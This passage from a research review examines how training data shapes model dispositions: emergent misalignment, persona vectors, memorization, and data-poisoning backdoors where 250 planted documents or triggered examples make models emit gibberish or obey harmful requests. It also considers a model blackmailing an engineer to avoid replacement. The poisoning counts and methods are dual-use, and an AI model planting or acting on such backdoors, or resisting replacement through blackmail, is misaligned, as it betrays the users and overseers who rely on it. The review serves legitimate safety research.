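The examples that mattered also differed between models. For car advice, the rankings from most pairs of models correlated at 0.3 to 0.6, and for career and education advice some correlations were negative. Rankings from two training runs of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. How vivid an example is to a human reader doesn't depend on the model, so vividness can't explain why an example matters to one model and not to another.

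### Web documents that resemble a bad character

Kowal's and Paulo's experiments all start with a pretrained model, so they can show which examples bring out a bad character but not which documents taught the model about it.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for web documents linked to emergent misalignment. They first identified features in four open models that became more active after fine-tuning on bad advice and that caused misalignment under steering. The strongest, in Gemma 3 27B, responds to requests that the model play an uncensored or evil assistant. Steering with it made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on bad advice. They then ranked a million web documents by how strongly the documents activated each of 23 such features.

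Many of the top documents were descriptions of fictional villains, stories of domination or first-person accounts of abuse. But features for sarcasm responded to a mocking tone in writing on many subjects, and many of the top documents were ordinary blog posts and opinion pieces. A trait may therefore draw on a style that appears in small amounts across the web as well as on dramatic stories.

The ranking doesn't show how common such text is, because the team sampled 24 topics equally rather than in proportion to their share of the web. The sample also came from a corpus built for Olmo 3, not from the models' own training data, which is secret. Average activation fell by a factor of 3 to 15 between the 1,000th and the 30,000th document, but this measures how closely documents match a feature, not how much they contributed to it. Chang and colleagues' work on facts showed that the two can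 be very different.

As a further test, the researchers trained the models on the documents they had found. For each of three features, they selected about 1,000 documents, had a language model write a question to go with each, and removed web clutter. In a second version, another model wrote a new question and answer, using each document only as inspiration. The table gives the share of misaligned answers after training at the same learning rate, with the share of incoherent answers in brackets.

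| Training data | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Human documents, tidied up | 2% (73%) | 5% (32%) |
| Synthetic answers inspired by those documents | 6% (16%) | 10% (10%) |
| Synthetic answers inspired by random documents | 4% (9%) | 4% (9%) |
| Bad medical advice | 28% (7%) | 35% (5%) |

The human documents mostly made the models incoherent. Gentler training kept the answers more coherent but produced almost no misalignment. Synthetic answers on the same themes were better at producing misalignment, even when the documents came from the other model's feature. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning attaches an existing character to the assistant's role, and that text in the form of an assistant's answers does this efficiently. On that reading, relevance matters more than vividness, since dull medical advice written as an assistant's answers caused far more misalignment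 than documents about villains. But the synthetic answers differed from the human documents in both format and authorship, so the experiment can't show which mattered.

The comparison with random documents suggests that subject matter also has an effect. Across both models and two learning rates, 5.2% of answers were misaligned after training on answers inspired by the selected documents, compared with 2.3% for random documents. However, the selected documents had also passed a filter for misaligned content, which the random ones apparently had not, so the features may explain only part of the difference.

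None of this tests how the documents affect a model during pretraining, because a finished chat model given 1,000 stories about villains has already learned a great deal about them. Vetter and colleagues say that the direct test, adding or removing such documents during pretraining or midtraining, was beyond their budget.

### When the directions form

If a few exceptional documents taught a model what evil is, its persona direction for evil should appear only after it had been trained on them. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) looked for the directions for four traits in 17 copies of Olmo 3 7B saved at different points in pretraining: evil, sycophancy (agreeing with users whether or not they are right), impoliteness and humour. The team described a character called Alex, who means to cause harm, and had the base model continue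 the text with what Alex would do on finding a neighbour's wallet, rather than giving it instructions. They then compared the model's activations with those for a harmless Alex.

Usable directions appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. They may have formed earlier, because the method doesn't work until a model can write coherent text.

This favours common text over rare text. Developers usually shuffle their data, so any one document has about a 1 in 450 chance of falling in the first 0.22%. The chance that at least one of ten exceptional stories falls there is only about 2%. The first 0.22% of Olmo 3's pretraining is still about 13 billion tokens, or roughly 100,000 novels, so it would have included plenty of cruelty.

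The early direction only roughly matched the final one. Their similarity was about 0.3, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, and it rose steadily as training continued. Rarer documents could have contributed to that later change. The model's examples of evil also changed, with sadism becoming more common early in training.

Some traits developed earlier than others. Evil reached full strength by about 12 billion tokens, while humour had barely emerged by the end of pretraining. Moskvoretskii and colleagues attribute the order to how common and how simple each trait is in the training text. They don't report in the main text how often each trait appears, and simplicity alone could explain why humour came last.

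Directions from early in pretraining still worked on the finished assistant, though post-training changed how strongly they affected behaviour. The team applied them after each of the three stages of Olmo's post-training. After training on example conversations, their effect weakened for impoliteness and grew for the other three traits. The effects for evil and sycophancy weakened after the next stage, which trains a model to prefer the better of two answers. The last stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, changed little.

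Most of these results held for a second model, Apertus 8B, but directions for evil extracted before it had pretrained on 13 trillion tokens had almost no effect on the finished chat model. Finding a direction for a trait also doesn't show how strongly a model is disposed to act on it. A model needs some representation of cruelty to understand a novel, even if it is rarely cruel as an assistant.

### Reducing a trait during pretraining

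In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) changed pretraining itself, though for toxic language, a simpler trait than malice. They trained models with 160 million to 1 billion parameters from scratch on a billion tokens of web text. Deleting whole documents had achieved little, as described earlier, so they changed the scoring method. They averaged the gradients for many toxic continuations, subtracted the average for harmless ones, and scored each token separately. They then selected about 2% of tokens, including the immediate neighbours of high-scoring ones, and reversed the sign of the loss on them, so that training made those tokens less probable.

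The toxicity test had each model continue a prompt 25 times. With the smallest model, at least one continuation was toxic for 56% of prompts after ordinary training and for 5% after training with the penalty. Penalising a token does more than remove it, so this drop doesn't show that 2% of the text had caused nearly all the toxicity. In the 1-billion-parameter model, adding a direction for toxicity to the activations made the ordinary version more toxic but had no effect on the penalised one. Subtracting it made the penalised version toxic on every prompt tested. The penalised version seems to have learned to avoid toxic text.

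The researchers also tried substituting clean text for the documents that a toxicity classifier flagged. This is a better guide to where the toxicity came from, and it reduced the figure for the smallest model from 56% to 30%. More than half of the toxicity on this measure therefore remained after the most obviously toxic documents were gone, though some toxic sentences probably survived inside long documents that the classifier passed.

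## Repeated documents: does the count or the share matter?

Researchers can test the effect of repetition by inserting chosen documents into a corpus a known number of times, training a model on it and testing what the model learned. Two large experiments of this kind appeared in October 2025, and their results seem to conflict. In one, the same number of copies had less effect in a larger corpus, which suggests that the share matters. In the other, the same number of documents had about the same effect in every corpus, which suggests that the count matters.

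*The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2022 study by Lee and colleagues in which models trained on an ordinary corpus produced ten times as much memorized text as models trained on the same corpus without its duplicates. It is less clear whether those duplicates would have the same effect if the rest of the corpus were larger.

### The same copies in a larger corpus

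*Hubble* inserted passages from books and Wikipedia, biographies, chat logs and test questions into ordinary web text. The researchers randomly assigned how many times each item appeared, which for most kinds of item was 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256. They deleted 7,540 web documents that overlapped with the inserted text to keep the counts accurate. They then trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. The insertions totaled about 80 million tokens in each corpus, or 0.08% of the smaller one and 0.016% of the larger one.

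The researchers tested memorization of book passages by measuring the probability that the model gave to the text. For biographies, they gave the model part of the text and asked for a missing detail, such as the person's university. On nearly all the tests, memorization rose more slowly with the number of copies when the corpus was larger. In the smaller corpus, 16 copies of a biography were enough for the 8-billion-parameter model to supply a missing detail almost every time when it was given the rest of the biography.

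The researchers conclude that memorization depends on how frequent a text is relative to the size of the corpus. Their results show that the number of copies isn't the only factor, but not that memorization depends on the share alone. If it did, 256 copies in the larger corpus would have exactly the same effect as 51 in the smaller one. The same number of copies had a weaker effect in the larger corpus, but that could also happen if far fewer than 256 copies were enough to match the 51.

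Model size also matters. The table shows how often each model gave a higher probability to a passage it had trained on than to one it had not. Guessing would score 50%. All the passages came from little-read books, and both models trained on 500 billion tokens.

| Copies of the passage | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 54% |
| 4 | 50% | 56% |
| 16 | 55% | 73% |
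| 64 | 73% | 99.6% |
| 256 | 99.9% | 100% |

The larger model did as well with 16 copies as the smaller one did with 64.

### 250 documents at every size

In the other experiment, Souly and colleagues planted documents in which a trigger phrase comes just before gibberish. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, using 100, 250 or 500 of these documents and three random seeds for each combination. To test each model, they added the phrase to ordinary prompts and measured how much less predictable the model's output became.

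Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the phrase when their training data included 250 planted documents, but none did with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. Models of different sizes picked up the behaviour after training on a similar number of planted documents, especially in the runs with 500.

The experiment rules out the possibility that only the share matters. In that case, the largest model would have needed about 22 times as many documents as the smallest, because it trained on about 22 times as much text. But the experiment can't rule out a weak effect of corpus size. If the smallest model had needed 110 documents and the largest 240, all the runs with 100 documents would still have failed, and all those with 250 would still have succeeded. The similar timing across models makes a difference that large unlikely, though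 a smaller one is possible.

Souly and colleagues did find a weak effect of this kind in fine-tuning. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger, varying the total number of examples from 1,000 to 100,000. This formula fitted the results:

success rate = 0.86 · n^(−0.86^k)

Here n is the total number of examples and k is the number with the trigger. By this formula, a 50% success rate requires about 17 trigger examples out of 1,000, or about 20 out of 100,000. The share needed falls from 1.7% to 0.02%, while the count barely changes. The researchers warn that small changes to the data could have produced a different formula, so the exact numbers mean little.

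### Did larger models make up for larger corpora?

In the main runs of the trigger experiment, larger models trained on proportionally more data, whereas *Hubble* compared models of the same size trained on different amounts of data. Since larger models need fewer copies to memorize a document, the extra parameters in the trigger experiment might have cancelled out the effect of the extra data.

To check this, Souly and colleagues also trained their models with 600 million and 2 billion parameters on half and double the standard amount of data. A given number of documents still had a similar effect on models of the same size, even though the amount of data varied by a factor of four. That range is nearly as wide as the factor of five in *Hubble*. The ratio of data to parameters was also similar, at 10 to 40 tokens per parameter, compared with about 12 to 60 for the 8-billion-parameter *Hubble*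 models.

Model size is therefore probably not the main reason for the disagreement. Size may still have helped keep the number of documents constant from the smallest model to the largest, because no run held size fixed over such a wide range of data.

In a second check, the team took copies of a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model from three points in its pretraining, after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches of text. They trained all three on the same new behaviour, switching from English to German in response to a trigger. At the same learning rate, each copy learned it within about four batches, however much ordinary text it had already seen. This result is less informative than it looks, because the ordinary text came before the planted examples and so had no chance to overwrite them.

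### How other text can weaken an effect

A training step on a document doesn't depend on the size of the rest of the corpus. Corpus size can matter only through the other text the model trains on between and after the copies, and through the learning rate, which developers usually lower more gradually in longer runs. A passage with 256 copies came up about once every 190 updates in the smaller *Hubble* corpus and about once every 930 in the larger one. *Hubble* also found that models forget passages they stop seeing, so dilution may simply give a model more time to forget.

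This is an inference, but a simple model shows how forgetting could produce both results. Suppose each exposure adds 1 to the strength of what a model has learned, and that this strength fades at a constant rate g as the model trains on other text. If k exposures are spread evenly over T tokens, adding up what remains of each one gives a final strength of about

S = k · (1 − e^(−gT)) / (gT)

If the model forgets slowly, gT is small and S is close to k, so only the count matters. If it forgets quickly, gT is large and S is close to k/(gT). Doubling the corpus with k fixed then halves S, as it would if only the share mattered. The table gives the final strength after 256 exposures for three invented rates of forgetting.

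| Other text that halves the strength | Corpus of 100 billion tokens | Corpus of 500 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 10 billion tokens | 37 | 7 |
| 200 billion tokens | 216 | 122 |
| 2,000 billion tokens | 252 | 235 |

The model leaves out a good deal, including the falling learning rate and the diminishing returns from repetition. But if it is roughly right, whether count or share matters more depends on how fast a language model forgets the material, and the experiments got different results because language models forget book passages faster than they forget the trigger.

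### Why a trigger might last longer

One possible reason is that the planted documents contain less to learn. To memorize a passage of 1,000 characters, a model has to learn a long sequence of particular words. The planted documents have different openings and different gibberish, so the only useful thing a model can learn from them is that gibberish follows the phrase. However, *Hubble* found dilution even on tests that require very little, such as preferring a sentence from the training data to a paraphrase of it, so having little to learn doesn't always prevent dilution.

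A better reason, I would argue on the evidence so far, might seem to be

 the lack of any text that contradicts the rule. The trigger phrase appears nowhere else in the corpus, so no ordinary document teaches the model that something other than gibberish follows it. An invented biography has more competition. If it gives the university of someone called Dora, the web has plenty of other Doras who went elsewhere, and each of them may weaken the link a little.

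This fits the argument about conditional frequency. Gibberish follows the trigger phrase 100% of the time in both the smallest and the largest corpus, even though the trigger documents' share of the whole corpus fell by a factor of 22. The trigger experiment is therefore evidence against the hypothesis that share of the whole corpus matters, but it is what we would expect if share within the relevant context matters. The *Hubble* passages are harder to explain this way, because the opening of an inserted passage also has only one continuation in both corpora. A perfect predictor would have learned that continuation equally well in each, but the real models did not.

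Other results from Souly and colleagues suggest that contrary text weakens a learned behaviour more than unrelated text does. When they fine-tuned Llama on the trigger examples first and ordinary examples afterwards, it took about 100,000 ordinary examples to almost eliminate the behaviour. They also taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer in German after a trigger, using 90 or 180 examples, and then fine-tuned it on German questions with English answers. About 100 of these cut the trigger's success rate to below 30%. The comparison is rough because the models and behaviours differed, but the gap in the number of examples is very large.

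The tests may also explain part of the disagreement. In the table of book passages, both models score at least 99.9% with 256 copies, so a researcher who tried only that number would conclude that model size makes no difference. Similarly, 250 and 500 planted documents may be enough to hide a modest effect of corpus size, which would show up only with numbers close to the minimum.

### Copies, rearranged copies and paraphrases

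Exposures don't all have the same effect, which a simple count ignores. In the Pythia runs, Souly and colleagues found that models needed more planted examples when many of them came in the same batch. They suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour, and that examples sharing an update therefore each contribute less.

Identical copies also bring diminishing returns. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* compares two 3-billion-parameter models, each trained on about 103 billion tokens that included book excerpts repeated 1 to 128 times. One model always saw an excerpt in its normal order, while the other saw it with a middle section moved to the end, a common way to teach models to fill gaps. The section's boundaries changed each time, so the second model saw the same words in varied arrangements.

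The researchers then gave both models 100 tokens from an excerpt and counted the next 32 as memorized if the model gave that exact sequence a probability of at least 0.1%. Memorization rose quickly with identical copies and then began to level off. With varied cuts, it started more slowly but rose roughly in a straight line, and it was slightly ahead by 128 copies. Identical copies still led to more memorization overall, with 3,279 memorized stretches against 2,230, out of about 337,000. The model trained on varied cuts was better at producing text that partly matched the original.

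The corpus was the same size for every excerpt, so the experiment can't separate count from share. Half of the second model's ordinary web documents were also rearranged, so repetition was not the only difference. Still, the hundredth identical copy of a text seems to add much less than the hundredth variation on it.

Paraphrases vary the wording as well as the order. In two further runs, the *Hubble* team replaced the copies of each biography with an equal number of paraphrases that kept the same personal details. Given a whole biography with one detail missing, the 8-billion-parameter model chose the right answer 100% of the time after training on exact copies and 89% after training on paraphrases. Given only the person's name, the model trained on paraphrases did better, at least for biographies with many versions. The model seems to have learned a sequence of words from exact copies and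 facts about a person from paraphrases.

The advantage was not universal. The 1-billion-parameter model could not write out the details from a name after training on paraphrases. Both models also scored at chance on the original test questions after training on paraphrased versions, although models of this size and training could barely answer such questions.

Some exact copies even hurt performance. One set of questions comes in pairs that are almost identical but have opposite answers. After training on one question from a pair, the models did worse on the other than on questions they had never seen in any form. They had apparently learned the first question's answer without learning how to work it out.

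The chat logs come closest to a test of character. Each log had a speaker with an invented username and a persona that the log never stated in full, such as a dancer who can't stand country music. The models memorized the conversations, but they did little better than chance when asked which of ten personas belonged to a username. When the question was reversed, the larger model picked the right username out of ten 34% of the time at best, with 64 copies of the log. The researchers note that better prompts might improve these results, but a model can still memorize a conversation almost completely and identify little about the speaker's character.

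The smaller model memorized passages from popular books no better than passages from less popular ones, and the larger model did only slightly better. The team had expected popularity to help, because the web has more discussion of popular books. Retellings and reviews of a famous story about AI may therefore do little to help a model memorize its wording, though they could still teach the model what the AI in the story did.

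### Is redundancy more important than repetition?

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Frequency*, argue that researchers have paid too much attention to how often a passage is repeated and too little to its redundancy, meaning how predictable its tokens are. They gave Pythia models the first halves of about 10,000 short sequences from the models' training data. About 79% of the sequences that the models could complete were low in redundancy. This would be a point in favour of salience, because it suggests that dense, unpredictable text is easier to memorize.

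The evidence is weak, however. The abstract states the opposite, that more redundant content is more memorable. The paper's formula for redundancy can give only values between 1 and 2, but the averages it reports are between 4 and 4.5. Those numbers look like entropies measured in bits, for which a higher value means less redundancy, so the labels may be reversed.

Zhang and colleagues also report that repetition made little difference to memorized sequences, whose average score rose only from 0.95 to 0.99 as the number of repetitions went from 0 to 60. But they counted a sequence as memorized only if its score was above 0.5, and an average of 0.95 could hardly rise further. The result is therefore little evidence of whether repetition helped the models memorize those sequences.

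### Making the alternative more common

*Hubble* and the main trigger experiment both varied the amount of unrelated text. For a disposition, the amount of competing text may matter more. A November 2026 study of models that predict physical motion from video varied the amount of competing data.

Xiao, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Favor Learned Priors over Visual Evidence*, simulated collisions between two objects under physical rules that differed, for example, in how bouncy the objects were. A model receives a clip showing which rule applies, then predicts a new collision under the same rule. In training, the rare rules always made up 5% of the examples, while the common rules made up 5%, 20% or 80%. Because the total amount of training was fixed, the count and share of the rare rules stayed the same while the ratio of common to rare changed.

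One existing method, MaNGO, tended to predict motion closer to the common rule even when the clip showed a rare one. The evidence for this is a set of example trajectories, which is weaker than a measure of how often it happened. Raising the common rules' share of training to 80% also cut the share of all other cases from 90% to 15%, so a loss of variety could have contributed to the errors.

Their own method makes the influence of frequency explicit. It chooses a rare rule over a common one only if

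E(common) − E(rare) > τ · log(n(common) / n(rare))

E measures how badly a rule explains the clip, n is the number of training exposures, and τ sets how much weight frequency gets. If τ is 1, a common rule with 16 times as many exposures starts with an advantage of about 2.8, which the evidence from the clip has to overcome. This calculation has the same form as the earlier one about a careful assistant and a rogue AI, in which frequency set the starting odds and the prompt supplied the evidence. With this method, even a short clip greatly reduced errors at every ratio.

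Xiao and colleagues built the formula into their system, so it doesn't show how ordinary networks learn, and collisions are very different from character. But if language models behave similarly, adding examples of honest AIs could make dishonesty less likely in ambiguous situations, even with all the dishonest examples still in the data. A prompt that clearly called for a dishonest character could still produce one.

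### From a trigger to a disposition

The models in the trigger experiment learned an exception and otherwise behaved normally, so the experiment doesn't show that 250 stories about deceptive AI could make any model deceptive. In one of the fine-tuning runs by Souly and colleagues, 100 of the 1,000 examples showed the model obeying a harmful request that contained the trigger. The resulting model obeyed 96% of such requests but still refused all the harmful requests without the trigger. The training data included an equal number of refusals, which would have helped preserve the model's general disposition to refuse.

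The number of documents needed to change a general disposition should depend on how much text already bears on it. In the earlier example of 100 assistant transcripts, 5 of which show misbehaviour, adding 250 bad transcripts would raise the rate from 5% to 73%. If there were a million transcripts with the same initial rate, adding 250 bad ones would raise it to only 5.02%. The trigger is the extreme case, because the planted documents are the only ones that bear on it.

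This may be why share seemed to matter more than count in the fine-tuning studies of emergent misalignment by Wang, Paulo and their colleagues. Neither study used a trigger, so any good answers in the data directly counteracted the bad ones.

Some dispositions may be more like the trigger, though. A model also behaves conditionally if it blackmails an engineer only when its input shows that a company is about to replace it. Ordinary chatbot conversations almost never include that situation, so there may be little text that shows an AI calmly accepting replacement. If so, a small number of stories could have a large effect on the model's behaviour in that situation, and adding millions of ordinary conversations might not dilute it much. This is speculative, and a plot recognisable in many forms is much less distinctive than a unique phrase.

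Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more documents. A direct test for dispositions would use three training runs with the same number of documents about deceptive AI. The first would add unrelated text, the second stories about honest AI, and the third stories about honest AI in the exact situation under test. If unrelated text weakened the disposition as much as the stories did, forgetting would be the likely cause. If only the third run weakened it, the disposition would depend on the share of deceptive AI among documents about that situation.

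## Surprising, vivid and assertive text

The repetition experiments changed how many times a model saw a text. Testing salience requires keeping the number of exposures fixed and changing the text. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 do this, although most measure words, facts or opinions rather than dispositions such as honesty.

### One odd passage at a time

Sun and colleagues had a language model write 1,320 short passages, each containing one of twelve keywords, such as "vermilion", "haggis" or "electrician". The passages ranged from plain facts and boring anecdotes to fantasies and shuffled words. For each passage, they trained a fresh copy of a model on ordinary data, replacing one of the eight examples in each batch with the passage for 20 to 40 batches in a row. They then tested the copy with prompts that shared only the keyword's theme with the passage.

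After training on the passage that links joy with the colour vermilion, a model said that polluted water is "often a muddy brown, but it can also be vermilion". It also used the word for sand and human skin. Sun and colleagues call this leakage "priming", a term from psychology, and score it as

S = average over prompts t of P_after(k | t) / P_before(k | t)

Here k is the keyword. If the probability of "vermilion" rises from 0.00001 to 0.001 on every prompt about colour, the score is 100. The leakage was much weaker on prompts about other themes, such as countries or jobs.

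The team took eight measurements of each passage before training, including its length, its reading difficulty and the model's average loss on it. Of these, the keyword's probability at its place in the passage best predicted whether it would leak into other answers. Keywords with a probability below about one in a thousand leaked, while more predictable ones hardly did. The pattern held in three model families (PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama). In PaLM 2, three presentations of a passage, spaced 20 batches apart, were enough to produce it.

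Small denominators can't explain the main result, although they can inflate the ratio for a rare word like "vermilion". All 110 passages that share a keyword also share their test prompts, and therefore their denominators, yet the more surprising passages still leaked more. The leakage also showed up in text the models wrote, not only in their probabilities.

Paulo and colleagues found that a training example's loss predicted little or nothing about the effect of removing it. They measured loss over a whole answer, whereas the measure discussed here covers only the word whose leakage the researchers later measured. A passage can contain many improbable words even when the word that spreads is not one of them.

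### Keeping the claim but lowering the surprise

A correlation doesn't show that surprise causes leakage, so Sun and colleagues also changed the surprise directly. They had a language model rewrite the 48 passages that had leaked most, adding related words that led up to the keyword. One original claimed that a ripe banana is vermilion. The rewrite said that the banana is a bright red-orange instead of its usual yellow, and that "vermilion" is the more accurate word. The claim is the same, but the words before the keyword now make it easy to predict.

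The rewriting cut the priming score by a median of 75% in PaLM 2 and 50% in Gemma and Llama, and the models still learned the original passages. Some of the drop may come from choosing the 48 worst cases, since extreme scores tend to be less extreme when measured again. But plain rewording and spelling out the consequences of the claim both reduced priming less, so the choice of passages probably isn't the whole explanation.

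A more serious problem is that the rewriting moves the surprise to another word, "red-orange", instead of removing it. If the model now outputs that sand is red-orange, the score will miss it because it counts only "vermilion". Sun and colleagues suggest that future work could include synonyms and related terms. Without them, the test shows that a word leaks less when the preceding text makes it less surprising, but not that the strange claim has less effect overall.

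### Why the mechanism is still unknown

A natural explanation for the threshold is that an improbable word's logit has to rise by more before the word becomes likely, and the extra change might also affect the model's output on other prompts. The size of the initial gradient doesn't explain the threshold, because in the earlier calculation it is almost exactly the same for a token with a probability of 0.001 as for one with a probability of 0.00001.

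If so, leakage should grow as the model memorizes the passage. Over the first five training steps, leakage grew with memorization in PaLM 2, but not in Llama or Gemma. Another experiment suggests that memorization and leakage are partly separate. When Sun and colleagues undid the largest 8% of the parameter changes in PaLM 2, leakage fell by a median of 96%, but the model retained most of what it had learned. They say they don't yet understand the mechanism.

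Two studies of fine-tuning offer possible clues. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports that learning unfamiliar facts weakens a model's attention to the key names in a question, so that it relies too much on the surrounding words, and that this can spread to questions with similar wording. In the vermilion case, a model that pays less attention to "sand" and more to "the color of" might well answer with the colour it has just learned.

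*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) finds that learning new facts damages a model's existing knowledge more when the names in those facts overlap with names it already knows. Researchers taught models 10,000 invented facts about which country a place is in. When the places had random codes for names, the models' accuracy on facts they already knew fell by 2.1 percentage points. When the names were made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, it fell by 10.3 points. This fits the finding that leakage mostly stays within a theme. But overlap can't explain why surprise matters, because the random codes were more improbable than names like "Bergadena" and did less damage.

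### The river and the sandwich

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, got what looks like the opposite result. They studied why language models give such similar answers to open-ended requests, for example comparing time to a river whenever someone asks for a metaphor about it. They fine-tuned a base model, Llama 3.1 8B, on about a thousand examples, including 30 metaphors on other subjects and one for each of five test subjects: time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope. Then they asked the fine-tuned model for 100 metaphors on each test subject.

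When the added metaphor used the comparison that the model already favoured, such as the river, that comparison appeared in 48% to 92% of the answers. When it used the model's sixth favourite, the figure was 1% to 12%. In another run, the added metaphors were all about food, with time as a sandwich and nostalgia as a cupcake from a bakery that has closed. None of these took hold. In a further test on time alone, the river needed one copy and the sandwich needed five to seven. (The model went through the data about 14 times, so this means about 14 exposures for the river and 70 to 98 for the sandwich.)

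Surprising text spreads more in one study and has hardly any effect in the other, mostly because the studies measured different things. Sun and colleagues report how many times more probable a word became, while Fortier and colleagues report how often the model used it. The invented numbers below show how much these two measures can differ.

| Comparison for time | Probability before | Probability after | Ratio | Change in share of answers |
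|---|---|---|---|---|
| River | 50% | 80% | 1.6 | +30 points |
| Sandwich | 0.001% | 1% | 1,000 | +1 point |

The sandwich example had far more effect when measured by the ratio, but it barely changed the answers, and a sample of 100 could easily contain no sandwiches. Fortier and colleagues also used a common setting that discards the least likely continuations, which makes a 1% answer even harder to see.

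One of their own results suggests that the food metaphors had some effect. In a version of the experiment that trained all of the model's parameters, the model compared nostalgia to a photograph, its usual comparison, in 79% of answers without the food metaphors in training and 32% with them. No answer mentioned cupcakes. The drop could be chance, but measuring only whether the model adopted the food metaphors would miss it.

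The experiments also differed in how much of the training data the odd passage made up. In Sun's main experiments, it was an eighth of every batch for at least 20 batches in a row. In Fortier's, it was about one example in a thousand, so there was much more other data to counteract its effect.

*Believe It or Not* supports Fortier and colleagues' findings on which claims models come to believe. Its researchers trained 24 false facts into a 70-billion-parameter model, and the probability the model gave a false fact beforehand predicted success well, with an r² of about 0.6 on most tests. Plausible falsehoods were usually well established after 10,000 documents, while absurd ones still became stronger with more. Belief in the absurd ones was also fragile. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law in physics problems, but called it false when asked to find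 the mistake in a text that stated it.

The right way to measure a disposition depends on the concern. For how a model usually behaves, the share of answers is the right measure, and text that fits what the model already expects has the advantage. But if training raised the rate of blackmail from one in a million relevant conversations to one in a thousand, a test with a few hundred prompts would probably find no cases, while a system with a billion users would produce many more than before. Surprising text could therefore matter a good deal for rare behaviour, even if it never changes the typical answer.

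Neither study gives much support to the idea that frequency alone explains a model's dispositions. Fortier and colleagues mention a preliminary analysis in which a comparison's frequency in pretraining text did not by itself predict whether a model favoured it, though they also say they did not analyse pretraining corpora directly.

### Moral words and cold steel

The most direct test of vividness comes from research on animal welfare.

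In *Assert, don't describe*, Brazilek and Dunn (2026) wrote 1,000 pairs of passages, each about 140 characters long. The two passages in a pair share a topic, such as an animal trapped in a ventilation shaft, and are meant to differ in only one of ten features. For example, one version mentions a moral duty and cruelty, while the other mentions a protocol and the risk of contamination. For each feature, they fine-tuned one copy of a base model on the 100 passages that had it and another on the 100 that lacked it. They did this with two models and five random seeds, making 200 training runs.

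They tested each copy on 50 questions about animal welfare. Each question had two answers with nearly the same vocabulary, one of which favoured the animals. The preference score is the average log-probability per token of the pro-welfare answer minus that of the other. The table shows how much higher the score was after training on passages with the feature than on passages without it. An asterisk marks statistically significant results.

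| Feature | Llama 3.2 1B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty | +0.192* | +0.013 |
| Moral vocabulary | +0.174* | +0.073* |
| Emotion words | +0.171* | +0.043 |
| Evaluative claims | +0.164* | +0.039 |
| Story form | +0.162* | +0.029* |
| Severe harm | +0.103* | +0.110* |
| Set in the present | +0.069* | +0.069* |
| First person | +0.003 | not significant |
| Concrete sensory detail | −0.064* | −0.072* |
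| Hedging | −0.142* | −0.095* |

In these results, different ways of making a passage vivid had different effects. Emotion, severity and story form strengthened the pro-welfare preference, at least in the smaller model, while sensory detail weakened it in both models. A passage in which a crew member feels cold steel and hears claws scraping on metal produced a weaker pro-welfare preference than a flat account of the same moment.

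Before fine-tuning, both models preferred the pro-welfare answer on 48 of the 50 questions. Many of the training runs therefore lowered the preference. Llama's score fell from 0.774 to 0.688 after training on confident passages and to 0.496 after training on tentative ones, so the effect of certainty was to make the loss smaller. Of the features that helped Llama, only moral vocabulary, evaluative claims and severe harm raised the score above its starting point. Mistral mostly stayed at or slightly above its starting score of 0.594, and moral vocabulary was the only favourable feature to raise it by a wide margin.

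Brazilek and Dunn conclude that text must assert a position for a model to learn it, and that a description of a scene teaches the model only about the scene. This explains the effect of moral vocabulary well, but the effects of other features less well. Severe harm had the largest effect of any feature on Mistral, yet their example of it only describes an animal bleeding from deep cuts and struggling to breathe. Their example of certainty asserts only that sensors have confirmed an animal's location, which isn't a position on animal welfare.

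The certainty and hedging tests are also nearly the same comparison in reverse. In Llama, confident wording helped by a similar amount in both, but in Mistral it helped by 0.095 in one and 0.013 in the other, which suggests that the choice of passages matters a lot. Running five seeds doesn't test this, because every seed used the same 100 passages. The severe-harm pairs also differ in content as well as wording, since one animal is badly injured and the other is resting comfortably.

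The researchers first tried to score pairs of passages, like a lurid and a flat account of the same event, with an attribution method related to influence functions. The effects shrank towards zero as the researchers added more pairs, and the largest ones changed sign. The gradients of two nearly identical passages are so similar that noise obscures the difference.

Evidence on facts gives some support to the advice to write assertively. In *Believe It or Not*, the researchers rewrote a set of weak training documents in several ways. Stating the false fact more directly and removing inconsistencies both helped a great deal. Making the documents more realistic mattered much less.

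### Beliefs that the text hardly ever names

A text can also convey a position that nobody in it states. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, started from the theory behind cognitive behavioural therapy, which holds that a few core beliefs about oneself shape how a person reacts to events. They generated short reactions to everyday situations, such as a late bus, from the point of view of someone who believed they were worthless, unlovable or incapable, or who believed the opposite of one of these. They generated about 343 reactions for each of the six beliefs, and at most 1.2% of the reactions for any belief contained a word that named it.

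The researchers trained ten models, with 1.7 billion to 70 billion parameters, on the reactions for one belief at a time. They then tested the models on kinds of questions that weren't in the training, such as how the model would explain an event or cope with it. Each question had six possible replies, one for each belief, and the reply the model gave the highest probability counted as its choice. After training, the models chose the reply for the trained belief on 31% to 41% of questions, up from about 17%, which is chance.

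The change also affected other tasks. Models trained on the reactions of someone incapable could answer about as many factual questions as models trained on the opposite belief. But on questions that both groups could answer, the first group chose "I don't know" about three to six times as often when it was an option.

Explicitness affected the size of the effect, but not how widely it spread relative to that size. Wu and colleagues divided the reactions into those that made the belief easy to infer and those that made it hard. Training on the harder half had a smaller effect overall, by 4.3 points.

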